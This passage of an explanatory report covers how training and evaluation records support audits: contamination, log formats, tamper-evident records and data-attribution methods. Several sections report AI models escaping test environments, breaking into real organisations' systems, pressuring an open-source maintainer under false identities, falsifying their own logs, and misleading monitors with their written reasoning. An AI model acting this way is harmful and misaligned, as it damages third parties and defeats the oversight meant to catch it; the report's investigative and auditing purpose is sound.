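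People without access to the training data must infer contamination from the model's behaviour. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 mathematics problems, and let them continue the text. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It also correctly answered 53.6% of the problems, although it was given only part of each one. It completed none of the problems in a set published after Qwen2.5 was released.

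This is strong evidence that Qwen2.5 had trained on many of the problems, since a model is unlikely to guess the exact wording of a question. But Alibaba has not published the training data, so the test can't show which documents contained the problems, how often the model saw them or at what stage of training. A low completion rate wouldn't prove that a model hadn't seen the problems, because it may have learned from a question without being able to reproduce it.

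The contamination also affected research on training methods. Other researchers had reported that reinforcement learning improved Qwen's performance on math problems even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that could not have leaked into the training data. Only correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on these problems.

Test questions that leaked into the training data don't always raise a score, as Olmo 3's results on GSM8K suggest. An investigator with records of both the training data and the model's answers can compare its scores on leaked and unleaked questions, but any difference might arise because the leaked questions are easier or more famous.

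A model can also obtain the answers during the test. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), an OpenAI model escaped its test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for solutions to the benchmark it was attempting. A transcript of the test could reveal this, but a search of the training data would not.

Joint records can also show why a score might be misleading. Qwen3 32B scored Olmo 3's conversational responses during RL, so an evaluator who used the same model as a grader would partly be measuring how well Olmo had learned to get high scores from that grader. And if a developer tests 20 checkpoints on one benchmark and releases the best, some of its lead is probably luck, but its own evaluation record would not show that the other 19 were tested.

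### Anthropic searches its archive

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July 2026, and Anthropic began searching its stored transcripts two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations on the first day of the search and identified three incidents the next day.

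In these tests, the model had to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data. In six runs, Claude models had instead gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Four of those runs affected the same organisation and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments, and a misunderstanding between it and Anthropic had left them connected to the internet without either company knowing. The first two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

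The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so the evidence had been in storage for about three months. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and even a 10% sample would probably have missed them all.

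The first search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while assembling files for METR, an independent evaluator. These runs included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. These came from its Frontier Red Team (which tests models for dangerous abilities), many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, RL environments and the logs of subagents (helpers that an agent starts). A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

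Without the archive, Anthropic could not have found the incidents or told the affected organisations about them. It also used the transcripts to correct its own account. In July, it had written that the models believed the real systems were part of the exercise. After rereading the transcripts and replaying parts of them with changes, it said it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements.

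The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could search on this scale. It also notes that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it. A developer that keeps no transcripts, or never searches them, may therefore have nothing to report.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, discovered its own incident without searching an archive. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July 2026 and stopped the evaluation within about an hour. Over the following days, staff reviewed all 122 of the evaluation's runs, using both automated scanning and expert reading.

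They found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure one of its maintainers, who refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

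Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in 21% of AISI's runs, while Anthropic found incidents in only six of 141,006. We can learn little about the models from comparing these rates, because the setups were so different. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, as was usual in its tests, and Anthropic's total covers many models and many kinds of test.

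AISI knew what each agent had been told, so it could also check whether faulty prompts explained the unsanctioned actions. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt had led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the intended limits. But agents with the right instructions also took unsanctioned actions in some runs, so the faulty prompts can't be the whole explanation.

The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. An evaluator who treated the 122 runs as separate trials would overestimate how much evidence they provide. The record therefore needs to list each run's start time and anything outside the test environment that several runs could reach.

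After the incident, AISI began to audit its past evaluations. It had scanned around 40,000 older transcripts, containing close to four million messages, for similar behaviour by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The article does not include any findings from the scan. AISI resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October, with tighter network controls and monitoring during each run, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

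### What an automated scan can miss

Nobody can read 481 million transcripts, so another model has to do most of the reviewing, and it can examine only the material it finds or is given. Anthropic's first search failed because the agent never found some of the relevant files. In the wider search, Claude did not review the 98% of transcripts that the first stage had set aside. That stage looked for internet access, so it was poorly suited to finding misconduct confined to a test environment.

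The written reasoning of the model under review can also mislead the reviewer. Anthropic ran one of its regular monitors, based on Claude Opus 4.8, on the most serious Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the reasoning was removed, it flagged about 50%. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that models' invalid justifications could make monitoring harder.

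Removing the reasoning sometimes makes a scan worse. In the incident involving an internal research model, the actions and their results alone did not trigger the monitor, which succeeded only because the model had identified the harm in its written reasoning. An investigator with enough computing power should run the scan both with and without the reasoning, and have people read the cases where the two disagree.

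The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring but a weak test. A scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. Checking a sample of the unflagged transcripts by hand would not be enough either. If people read 3,000 of them at random and found no incidents, as many as one in 1,000 could still contain one, which would mean hundreds of thousands of missed cases. I think a better test would be to hide realistic, invented incidents of several kinds among the transcripts and count how many the scan finds.

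### Log formats

AISI's open-source evaluation software, Inspect, writes a log for each evaluation. The log includes the task and its version, the dataset, the model's name, the generation settings, the versions of key software and the number of tokens used. For each question, it contains the input, the expected answer, the messages, the tool calls and the score. An evaluator can apply a new grader to a saved log without running the model again.

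Inspect can save only what passes through it or what the evaluator enters. If a model runs on its developer's servers, the log has the model's name but no hash of its weights, and Inspect can't detect which filters the developer applied. Some developers return only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none of it. Inspect also saves the evaluator's settings for the test environment, but a setting that blocks internet access doesn't prove that the block worked. Evaluators can list broken tasks in a free-form field, but other people may not think to look there.

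Other evaluation programs save their results in different formats, which makes the results hard to combine. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a project of the EvalEval Coalition research group, offers a shared schema, a fixed set of fields covering the model, the metric, the source of the result, and whether the evaluator is the model's developer or an outsider. A second file can hold the results for each question, but it is optional because the project also accepts scores from papers and leaderboards. Some entries therefore contain little more than a score.

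A complete log can still be too long to follow. AISI has released an open-source tool, Transect, that helps evaluators trace an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

Neither Inspect nor the shared schema links a result to the model's training data. To check for contamination, an investigator would first have to match the model in the evaluation log to a checkpoint in the developer's training records, and a product name may not be enough to do that.

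## Showing that the record is complete and unaltered

An outsider who receives a developer's training and evaluation records has to decide whether to believe them, because the developer wrote them, chose which ones to hand over and may be under suspicion. An auditor may want evidence for any of four claims, which need different methods.

| Claim | Method | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| This file has not changed | A hash or hash tree, checked against a copy that someone else holds | That the contents are true, or that training used the file |
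| This record was made at the stated time | An append-only log with outside timestamps | That the event happened as described |
| This checkpoint came from this data | Rerunning parts of the training, or attested hardware | That the parts nobody reran are honest |
| Nothing was left out | Compute totals, random tracing and planted test items | That there are no small omissions |

### Hashes and hash trees

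Anyone who edits a file can also compute its new hash, so a hash is useful only if the auditor compares it with a value the developer can't edit, such as one published before the dispute began. Tximeta makes the same kind of comparison when it looks up a reference in its table.

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, reduces many hashes to one. Suppose a dataset has four files, A, B, C and D:

1. The developer hashes each file, which gives a, b, c and d.
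2. It joins a and b and hashes the result to get e, then does the same with c and d to get f.
3. It joins e and f and hashes the result to get the root, which it publishes.

Later, an auditor asks to see file C. The developer hands over C along with d and e. The auditor hashes C to get c, combines c with d to get f, and combines e with f. If the result matches the published root, C is the file the developer committed to, and the auditor has not needed to see the other three files. Even for the 9.7 billion web documents left after Olmo 3's filtering, checking one document would take 34 hashes, or about a kilobyte.

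The root can reveal changes only to the data used to build the tree. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a training ledger whose tree is built from document identifiers. Unless those identifiers are computed from the text, someone could rewrite a document without changing the root.

### Dating and signing the record

An append-only log accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. In the prototype by Ojewale and colleagues, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If someone edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. But an administrator with full access could edit entry 40 and recompute every later hash, and the chain would pass the check.

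Sending the latest hash to an outside timestamping service at regular intervals closes this gap. Once the service holds the hash for 1 March, nobody can rewrite the earlier entries without detection. The timestamp shows only that the entries existed by then, not that they are true. A developer could also timestamp several versions of a record and later produce the most convenient one, so the auditor needs the full list of submissions. AI models have falsified small parts of their own logs, so only systems that the model cannot alter should write the records.

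A digital signature shows who vouches for a file. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for signing models. A single signature covers a list of file hashes, which can include those of the weights, configuration files, tokenizer and datasets.

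Developers who sign only the weights leave the other files unprotected. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates that wrap a user's message before it reaches the model. Signing the weights did not stop the attack, but signing the whole release and checking it before use would have.

Signing keys can leak, so the open-source project Sigstore replaces long-lived keys with temporary certificates. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the signing program obtains a certificate tied to the identity of a developer or a training system, valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log, where the company can spot a model that an insider has released in its name. Users can still check the signature after the certificate expires because they also receive proof that the signature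 is in the log.

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that users still have to check signatures by hand when they download a model. A valid signature also doesn't establish the model's history. A company can sign weights and a dataset together even if it never trained the weights on that dataset. Maruseac and colleagues list information about training data sources as future work.

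Signatures may not stay reliable for as long as an audit needs them. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so it is unclear whether any model signatures are affected. If a signature method fails, a forger could sign a false record and backdate it. An auditor could still trust an old signature if an independent log had recorded it before the failure. The findings do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, so developers could use those to re-sign records they expect to keep for years.

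### Attested hardware

In hardware attestation, the processor hashes the software loaded at launch and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. An auditor can then check that a machine started the approved training program. The program reads its training data after launch, so it must also hash that data and sign the hashes for the auditor to check which data it read.

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the slowdown from the protected mode that supports attestation. On one machine with eight processors, training took 11% to 13% longer in two setups and 24% longer in a third, which used lower-precision numbers. Nearly all the extra time came from encrypting traffic between processors. They work for a company in this field, and they did not test whether the protection holds against an attacker.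 They also did not measure training across several machines, where the protected mode blocks a fast way of moving data, so the slowdown may be larger for a frontier run.

### Proof-of-training-data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use the term "proof-of-training-data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a model. Their own proposal needs no special hardware:

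1. The developer hashes every training document, joins the hashes with a random number of its choice, and hashes the result to get a seed.
2. A public program turns the seed into the model's starting weights and the order of the documents. The developer keeps the last documents in that order out of training, for comparison.
3. The developer trains the model, saves checkpoints at regular intervals, and gives the verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
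4. The verifier recomputes the seed and confirms the starting weights and the order.
5. For every segment (the training between two checkpoints), the verifier tests whether the model memorised a sample of the documents at the right time.
6. The verifier reruns a few segments and compares the results with the reported checkpoints.

The seed commits the developer to one dataset, because changing a single character in one document produces a completely different order of the data, which would not match the checkpoints. Without the seed, a dishonest developer could look for a harmless dataset, or a special arrangement of one, that seems to lead to the same final weights.

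The memorisation test compares how well a checkpoint predicts a training document with how well it predicts the held-out ones:

M = average loss on held-out documents − loss on the training document

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, so a higher M means stronger memorisation. Models fit recent text best and then partly forget it, so M for a document from the seventh segment should rise most at the seventh checkpoint. Testing 1% of the documents and checking the seed adds about 1.3% to the computation needed for training, not counting the reruns.

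The verifier chooses segments to rerun if the weights changed by an unusual amount or the memorisation pattern looks odd, and adds some at random. Two honest runs on different machines give slightly different weights, so the verifier calculates a relative error:

error = ‖W′ᵢ − Wᵢ‖ ÷ ½(‖W′ᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

Here Wᵢ₋₁ is the checkpoint at the start of the segment, Wᵢ is the reported checkpoint at the end, W′ᵢ is the verifier's version, and the double bars denote the distance between two sets of weights. If both runs moved the weights by 10 units and ended 0.2 units apart, the error is 2%. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below a threshold, which they can set by repeating honest runs and seeing how much the results vary.

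Choi and colleagues tried to cheat their own tests in an 18-segment training run of GPT-2, a small language model. In one attack, they secretly added 5% of program code to a single segment. The memorisation test missed it because a verifier can't test documents they don't know about. But the weights had changed by a suspicious amount, and rerunning the segment exposed the addition. A developer could avoid the suspicious change by skipping some declared documents to make room for the secret ones, though the memorisation test is quite good at finding skipped documents.

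The method would still miss a modest addition to a few segments. Choi and colleagues therefore say that it can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning (RL), because the rollouts don't exist when the developer has to compute the seed. OpenAI traced the goblins to a reward used in RL, so the method would not have covered the stage where the habit began.

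### Training that others can repeat exactly

A tolerance for small differences can also let a dishonest developer make small changes undetected. The differences arise because different processors add long lists of numbers in different orders, and computers round after every addition, so the order can change the total. With three significant digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

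*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 1.6-billion-parameter model with the order of every operation fixed. Anyone can replay a pretraining step on ordinary hardware, including an Apple computer, and should get exactly the same numbers. One undeclared document in that step would change the result. A single machine can't replay the whole run, so many volunteers have to share the work, and any steps that nobody replays remain unverified.

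Reproducible training is much slower. On 48 processors, standard software trained the same design on about 1.14 million tokens per second, while the reproducible version processed 217,500, 5.2 times slower. Hashing the model's full state after every step reduced this to 169,400, or 6.7 times slower than the standard software. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of the slowdown from hashing, but few frontier developers would accept even training that is 5.2 times slower.

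Exact replay has much less overhead if the auditor uses the same type of processor and software as the developer. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) applies this to companies that fine-tune models for clients. The company commits to a record of every step and seals the log before the auditor draws the steps to rerun. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the method increased training time by 13.4% to 49.9%, depending on text length. Almost all of the increase came from making the calculations repeatable, while hashing and sealing added less than 1%.

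In one trial, the company's record gave the size of a weight update as zero, but the auditor reran the step and got about 0.085, so the auditor rejected the record. Random checks easily miss rare faults, however. An auditor who checks 10 of 200 steps at random has a 5% chance of finding the fault if one step is bad, and only a 41% chance of finding any if ten are. In two tests with altered learning rates, concentrating on steps with unusual measurements cut the audit time by 49% and 67% compared with random checks. When the company had skipped updates instead, the bad steps looked ordinary, and the same strategy took 38% longer than random checks.

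All these methods require the developer to show the auditor its data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this by proving a statement without revealing the private information behind it. But Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider it impractical to prove the full training of a large language model this way. An earlier system needed about 15 minutes per training step for a small network, and at that rate an 18,000-step run would take half a year to prove. Their system instead proves how a fixed checkpoint scores on texts the auditor chooses afterwards. It took 131 seconds to prove the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model, but the proof contains no information about which data the model was trained on.

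### Looking for what is missing

The claim that nothing has been omitted is the hardest of the four to check, because an auditor can't ask about a dataset or training run they have never heard of. A run that nobody logged leaves no broken link in a hash chain. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance and reserve the highest for audits that can rule out significant deception by the company. They say the top two are not yet feasible. An auditor can still make large omissions difficult to hide.

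An auditor can compare the computing power used with the training logged. Olmo 3's larger model processed 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining text in about 977,000 processor-hours, or 5.6 million tokens per processor-hour. If an auditor ran the same code on the same kind of cluster and it processed 7 million tokens per processor-hour, the logged training would account for only about 80% of the time, and the developer would have to explain the rest. Crashes and restarts could innocently explain some of it. Open-1B's developers lost 1.7 of their 29.5 days to failures and other engineering problems.

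An auditor comparing the processor-hours used with those in the training log should take the total from electricity meters, cloud bills or the cluster's scheduling system, because a developer that hides a run from the log could also leave it out of its own totals. The comparison could reveal a large secret run, but fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples would take too little processor time to notice. Even 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining time would be enough to train on 55 billion tokens.

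Auditors can also check for missing records by picking items at random from outside the log, such as checkpoints in storage, jobs in the scheduling system or responses from the released model, and looking for the matching records. Starting from the log and looking for the files shows only that the listed files exist. If 2% of the items have no record, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor should draw the sample, preferably from a system that the training team can't edit, since someone could delete a checkpoint together with its record.

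An auditor could test whether the record is complete by planting 100 distinctive but harmless documents in the raw data and later checking what happened to each one. A complete record would show which filter removed a document or when training used it. If ten are missing from the record, it probably omits other documents from the same source. The auditor can also run the memorisation test on the final model. If the model predicts a planted document much better than similar documents that the auditor kept private, but the record doesn't list it, the developer has probably left some training data out of the record.

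The developer must not know which documents are planted, or it could record those carefully and neglect the rest. A model may fail to memorise a document that appeared only once in its training data, so a negative result is weak evidence that the document wasn't used. The auditor also can't use planted documents to check a source they had no chance to add them to, such as a private dataset that the developer bought and never mentioned.

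## Methods for linking a behaviour to training examples

Even with a complete and accurate record, an auditor has trillions of tokens that might explain one odd response. Searching the training text for the words of the response is the way to narrow them down that takes the least computation. Influence functions, which estimate each example's effect on the model, take far more. Developers can also build tracing into training, and outsiders without the data can run some other tests.

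### Text matching

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares a response with all the training data of OLMo 2 32B, about 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. The tool took an average of 4.46 seconds per response on 98 real conversations.

The tool is fast because its developers sorted the data beforehand. They listed every position in the training text and sorted the list, like a dictionary, by the words that start at each position. To look up a phrase, the program goes to the middle of the list, checks whether the phrase comes before or after that point, and repeats this with the half that could contain it. A list of 4.6 trillion entries takes about 42 such steps.

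A single lookup also finds the longest match. Suppose a response contains "the cat sat on the roof", while the training text has only "the cat sat on the mat". The response's phrase would fall right beside the training phrase in the list, so the lookup finds the five words they share. OLMoTrace runs this lookup from every position in the response in parallel. It keeps the matches with the rarest combinations of words, about one for every 20 tokens of the response, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. The system runs on ordinary processors with 40 terabytes of fast disk. As in a search for leaked test questions, the index has to cover every training stage, including the rollouts from RL.

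A match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that they caused the response. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, OLMo solved a competition problem by calculating, in one line, that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten. That line appears word for word in its fine-tuning data. The model may have memorised the line, but it may also have worked it out, since many correct solutions would contain the same calculation. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the response, or even as evidence that it is true.

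Text matching can also miss the real source if the model changes the wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tests OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks a long match into short fragments that many other files share. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method for ranking the true source highly.

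Some behaviours leave very little text to match. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgements by OLMo 2. About 86% of the matched text was in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. The low share for decisions is partly expected because they are short, but an auditor would most want to explain the decision.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example had counted slightly more. Let f be a number that measures the behaviour, such as the probability that the model gives to a particular response. The influence of example z on f is:

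influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, meaning how the model's error on z changes as each weight changes. Training moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error, which explains the minus sign.
- H, the Hessian of the total loss, measures how sharply the error on all the training data curves as the weights move. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the push from z into a movement of the weights. If the other examples hold a weight firmly in place, it moves only a little.
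- ∇f is the gradient of f, which converts the movement of the weights into a change in behaviour.

The calculation is easy to follow for a model with one weight, θ. Suppose we fit θ to the numbers 1, 2 and 6 by least squares, with half the squared distance as the loss on each number. The best fit is the mean, 3. We want to know how the 6 affects θ, so f is θ.

1. The gradient of the loss on the 6 is θ − 6 = −3.
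2. Each number adds 1 to the Hessian, so H = 3.
3. The gradient of f is 1.
4. The influence is −1 × ⅓ × (−3) = 1.

Extra weight on the 6 therefore raises θ at a rate of 1 per unit of weight. Removing the 6 takes away one unit, so the estimated change is −1. But θ actually falls from 3 to 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2, so the true change is −1.5. The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature for all three numbers, when only two remain after the removal. Dividing by 2 instead of 3 would give the right answer. With a million numbers, dividing by 999,999 instead of 1,000,000 would hardly change the estimate.

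Large language models raise other difficulties. The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 7 billion weights it would fill about 100 million terabytes at two bytes per entry. The formula also assumes that training reached the lowest possible loss, but developers usually stop before then. And one document among billions has such a small effect that the variation between training runs with different random seeds could easily hide it.

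Researchers therefore compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers that roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are. They also simplify the Hessian. GradSim, the simplest method, leaves it out and only compares gradients. K-FAC treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the Hessian from two smaller matrices, while TrackStar estimates the Hessian from the gradients themselves. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, used such approximations to search an 8-billion-parameter model's training data, more than 160 billion tokens, without taking a sample.

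### Do influence scores pick out the right examples?

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested all three approximations on small models whose training data they controlled. They trained one model on a full set of text and another on the same text with some sentences removed, such as those containing words like "himself". If only the first model preferred "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself", it had probably learned this from the removed sentences. A good attribution method should rank those sentences near the top.

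For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked examples were of the right kind. For sentences with "himself" and similar words, the best method reached 30%, compared with 100% for an ordinary keyword search. For facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, the best result was 35%.

Some of the apparent mistakes may be real influences. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "The boy hurt himself", even though it doesn't contain "himself". Others look like faults in the method. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top examples for a fact mentioned only one of its two names, and 19% mentioned both. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." also ranked highly. Sindlinger and colleagues think this is because the method scales all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

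These scores came from ranking examples by how much more they favoured the correct sentence than an incorrect one. For some grammar patterns, including "himself", ranking by the correct sentence alone did not work well. An auditor could make a similar comparison by taking a response that mentions a goblin and replacing only that word. Examples that favour the original over the edited version would be more likely causes of the mention than examples that favour the whole response, because most of the response has nothing to do with goblins.

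Sindlinger and colleagues trained the largest models in the test on 5.6 billion tokens, about a thousandth of Olmo 3's pretraining text, and used a single seed for each. We don't know whether the methods would do better or worse on a frontier model.

### Social reasoning in Olmo 3

In *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues looked for the kinds of writing that support social reasoning in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They studied kinds of writing because they consider scores for single documents too noisy to interpret. They measured social reasoning with SocialIQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations, and used three other tests for comparison, one of scientific reasoning and two of knowledge.

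The team sorted the pretraining documents by 24 topics and 24 formats, which gave 576 categories, and sampled up to 10,000 documents from each, 5.68 million of the 1.26 billion in total. They used TrackStar to compare each sampled document's compressed gradient with the average gradient for a test's questions and correct answers, then averaged the resulting scores within each category.

The document gradients came from the base checkpoint and the question gradients from the fine-tuned model, which followed the test instructions more reliably. An investigator would therefore need both checkpoints as well as the data. *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), from the Allen Institute (Ai2), gives this as the reason for choosing Olmo. The whole project used about 37,000 processor-hours. At roughly $2 per hour, the rate implied by Ai2's price for training Olmo 3 Think, that would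 cost about $74,000 for a sample of one document in 220.

Social reasoning drew on different parts of the data than the other three tests did. Across the 576 categories, its scores correlated with theirs at only 0.06 to 0.22. The other tests' scores correlated much more closely with each other, at up to 0.86. The highest-scoring category for social reasoning was customer-support text about literature, at 16 standard deviations above the average category. The same category scored below average for the other three tests.

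But the category contains only about 34,000 documents. It ranks first because its documents score high on average, but it probably contributed very little to Olmo's social reasoning overall. Sampling each category in proportion to its size in the corpus would have shown which categories contributed most in total, but many small categories would have had too few documents to measure.

Matlin and colleagues checked the scores using unlearning, further training that removes the influence of chosen documents on the model. They compared the effects of unlearning high-scoring documents with those of unlearning random documents on the same topic.

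| Test | Extra loss of accuracy from forgetting high-scoring documents (median, percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Social reasoning (SocialIQA) | 1.60 |
| Science and technology knowledge | 0.20 |
| Social science knowledge | 0.17 |
| Scientific reasoning | −0.26 |

Only the result for social reasoning is convincing. For scientific reasoning, forgetting random documents did slightly more damage than forgetting high-scoring ones. Matlin and colleagues also found that high-scoring documents mattered in two other open models, but the map of useful categories differed, so an auditor can't assume that one model's map applies to another.

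Studies of fine-tuning data have had mixed results. Ai2 reports that the company Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples. However, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that no attribution method beat random filtering on most of the behaviours it covers.

### Teaching the model to name its sources

A developer can avoid these calculations by training the model to label its responses with their source. In DebugLM (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), each dataset has its own tag. The model trains on every example in two forms. One is the normal prompt and response, and the other adds a debug marker before the prompt and the dataset's tag after the response. After training, a developer can add the marker to any prompt, and the model writes its response followed by a tag. Users who don't know the marker see only normal responses.

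Mo and colleagues tried this on two 8-billion-parameter models, using four datasets for fine-tuning and a fifth for RL. On new questions from the five datasets, the models gave the right tag 95.9% and 95.7% of the time on average. But the datasets covered different subjects, such as invented authors, medical advice and dangerous knowledge, so the models could have done well just by recognising the subject. A separate 1-billion-parameter classifier, which had no access to the models' weights, scored higher, at 98.0% and 98.6%.

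Mo and colleagues argue that the tags reflect more than style. When they turned two of the datasets into multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers, DebugLM's accuracy stayed high while the external methods failed. This evidence is only partly persuasive, because DebugLM also receives the question as input, and the question may reveal which dataset it came from.

In another test, each question required facts from two sources. The models named both sources at least once in ten attempts more than 99% of the time, but answered only 30% and 21% of the questions correctly. A model that names the right sources but gets the answer wrong may be recognising the question's topic without using what it learned from those sources. A removal test on one of the datasets would help settle this.

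DebugLM also requires the developer to label every example with its source before training, and the developer can't add tags to a finished model without retraining it. Mo and colleagues leave open whether the method would work with millions of overlapping sources, and they warn that someone could train a model to give false tags. In the goblin case, a tag might have pointed to a set of RL tasks, but the fault was in the reward, which has no tag.

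### Tests for people without the data

An author or a clinic may want to know whether a company trained a model on their text but have no access to the company's records. Membership tests look for signs that the text was in the training data. A common test checks whether the model predicts the text unusually well, often by comparison with a second model. This test requires the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, which many companies don't provide.

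These tests can point to the wrong dataset. In *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on 7,000 real conversations between patients and doctors. They then supposed that its maker claimed to have used only conversations written by ChatGPT. A standard membership test wrongly supported this claim in every setting they tried. For example, when the maker had paraphrased the real conversations, the real conversations scored 0.411 and the ChatGPT ones 0.115, where a lower score is supposed to indicate training data. Huang and colleagues attribute this to ChatGPT's simpler writing, which is easier to predict whether or not the model has seen it.

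Huang and colleagues' own test needs only the model's responses. It has the model generate many examples, then checks whether they resemble the owner's data in meaning and word choice. Some of the clinic's typical words, such as "query" and "consult", stayed prominent in the model's output even after paraphrasing. Huang and colleagues report that the test also works on legal data. But it can only show that the model's output resembles a whole collection, not that the model trained on a particular document, and it might wrongly flag a model trained on a similar clinic's data.

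Hidden markers give stronger evidence, but the owner has to add them before publishing the text. Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, make them from invisible characters. Each marker consists of a cue and a reply. If a model has trained on the marked text, it may produce the reply when a prompt contains the cue, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

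The owner receives a set of markers, publishes one at random and keeps the rest secret. During the audit, they test every marker and count how often the model gives the corresponding reply. If the model never saw the text, the published marker is no more likely than any other to have the highest count. With 100 markers, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, a guarantee that an ordinary membership test doesn't give.

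In the experiments, the method detected 96.7% of cases where a model had trained on marked text, with no false alarms. It needed only 40 marked documents, or 4% of the fine-tuning data. The markers survived six standard data-cleaning programs, but a developer who looked for invisible characters could remove them. The experiments covered only fine-tuning, where each document has much more effect than it would have among the billions used in pretraining.

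The table compares the methods by the records they need and the conclusions they can support.

| Method | Records needed | What it can show | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching | Exact text from every training stage | Which documents contain the same words | Misses reworded sources and finds matches that had no effect |
| Influence functions | Training examples and checkpoints | Which examples, or kinds of text, probably encouraged a response | Unreliable for single documents |
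| Source tags | A source label on every example before training | Which dataset a response is associated with | May recognise the subject rather than the cause |
| Membership tests | The owner's text and similar text for comparison | Whether the model probably trained on a collection | Wrong results if one set of text is easier to predict |
| Hidden markers | Marked text and a set of unused markers | That the model trained on the marked text, with a known limit on false alarms | No use for text already published, and a developer can remove them |

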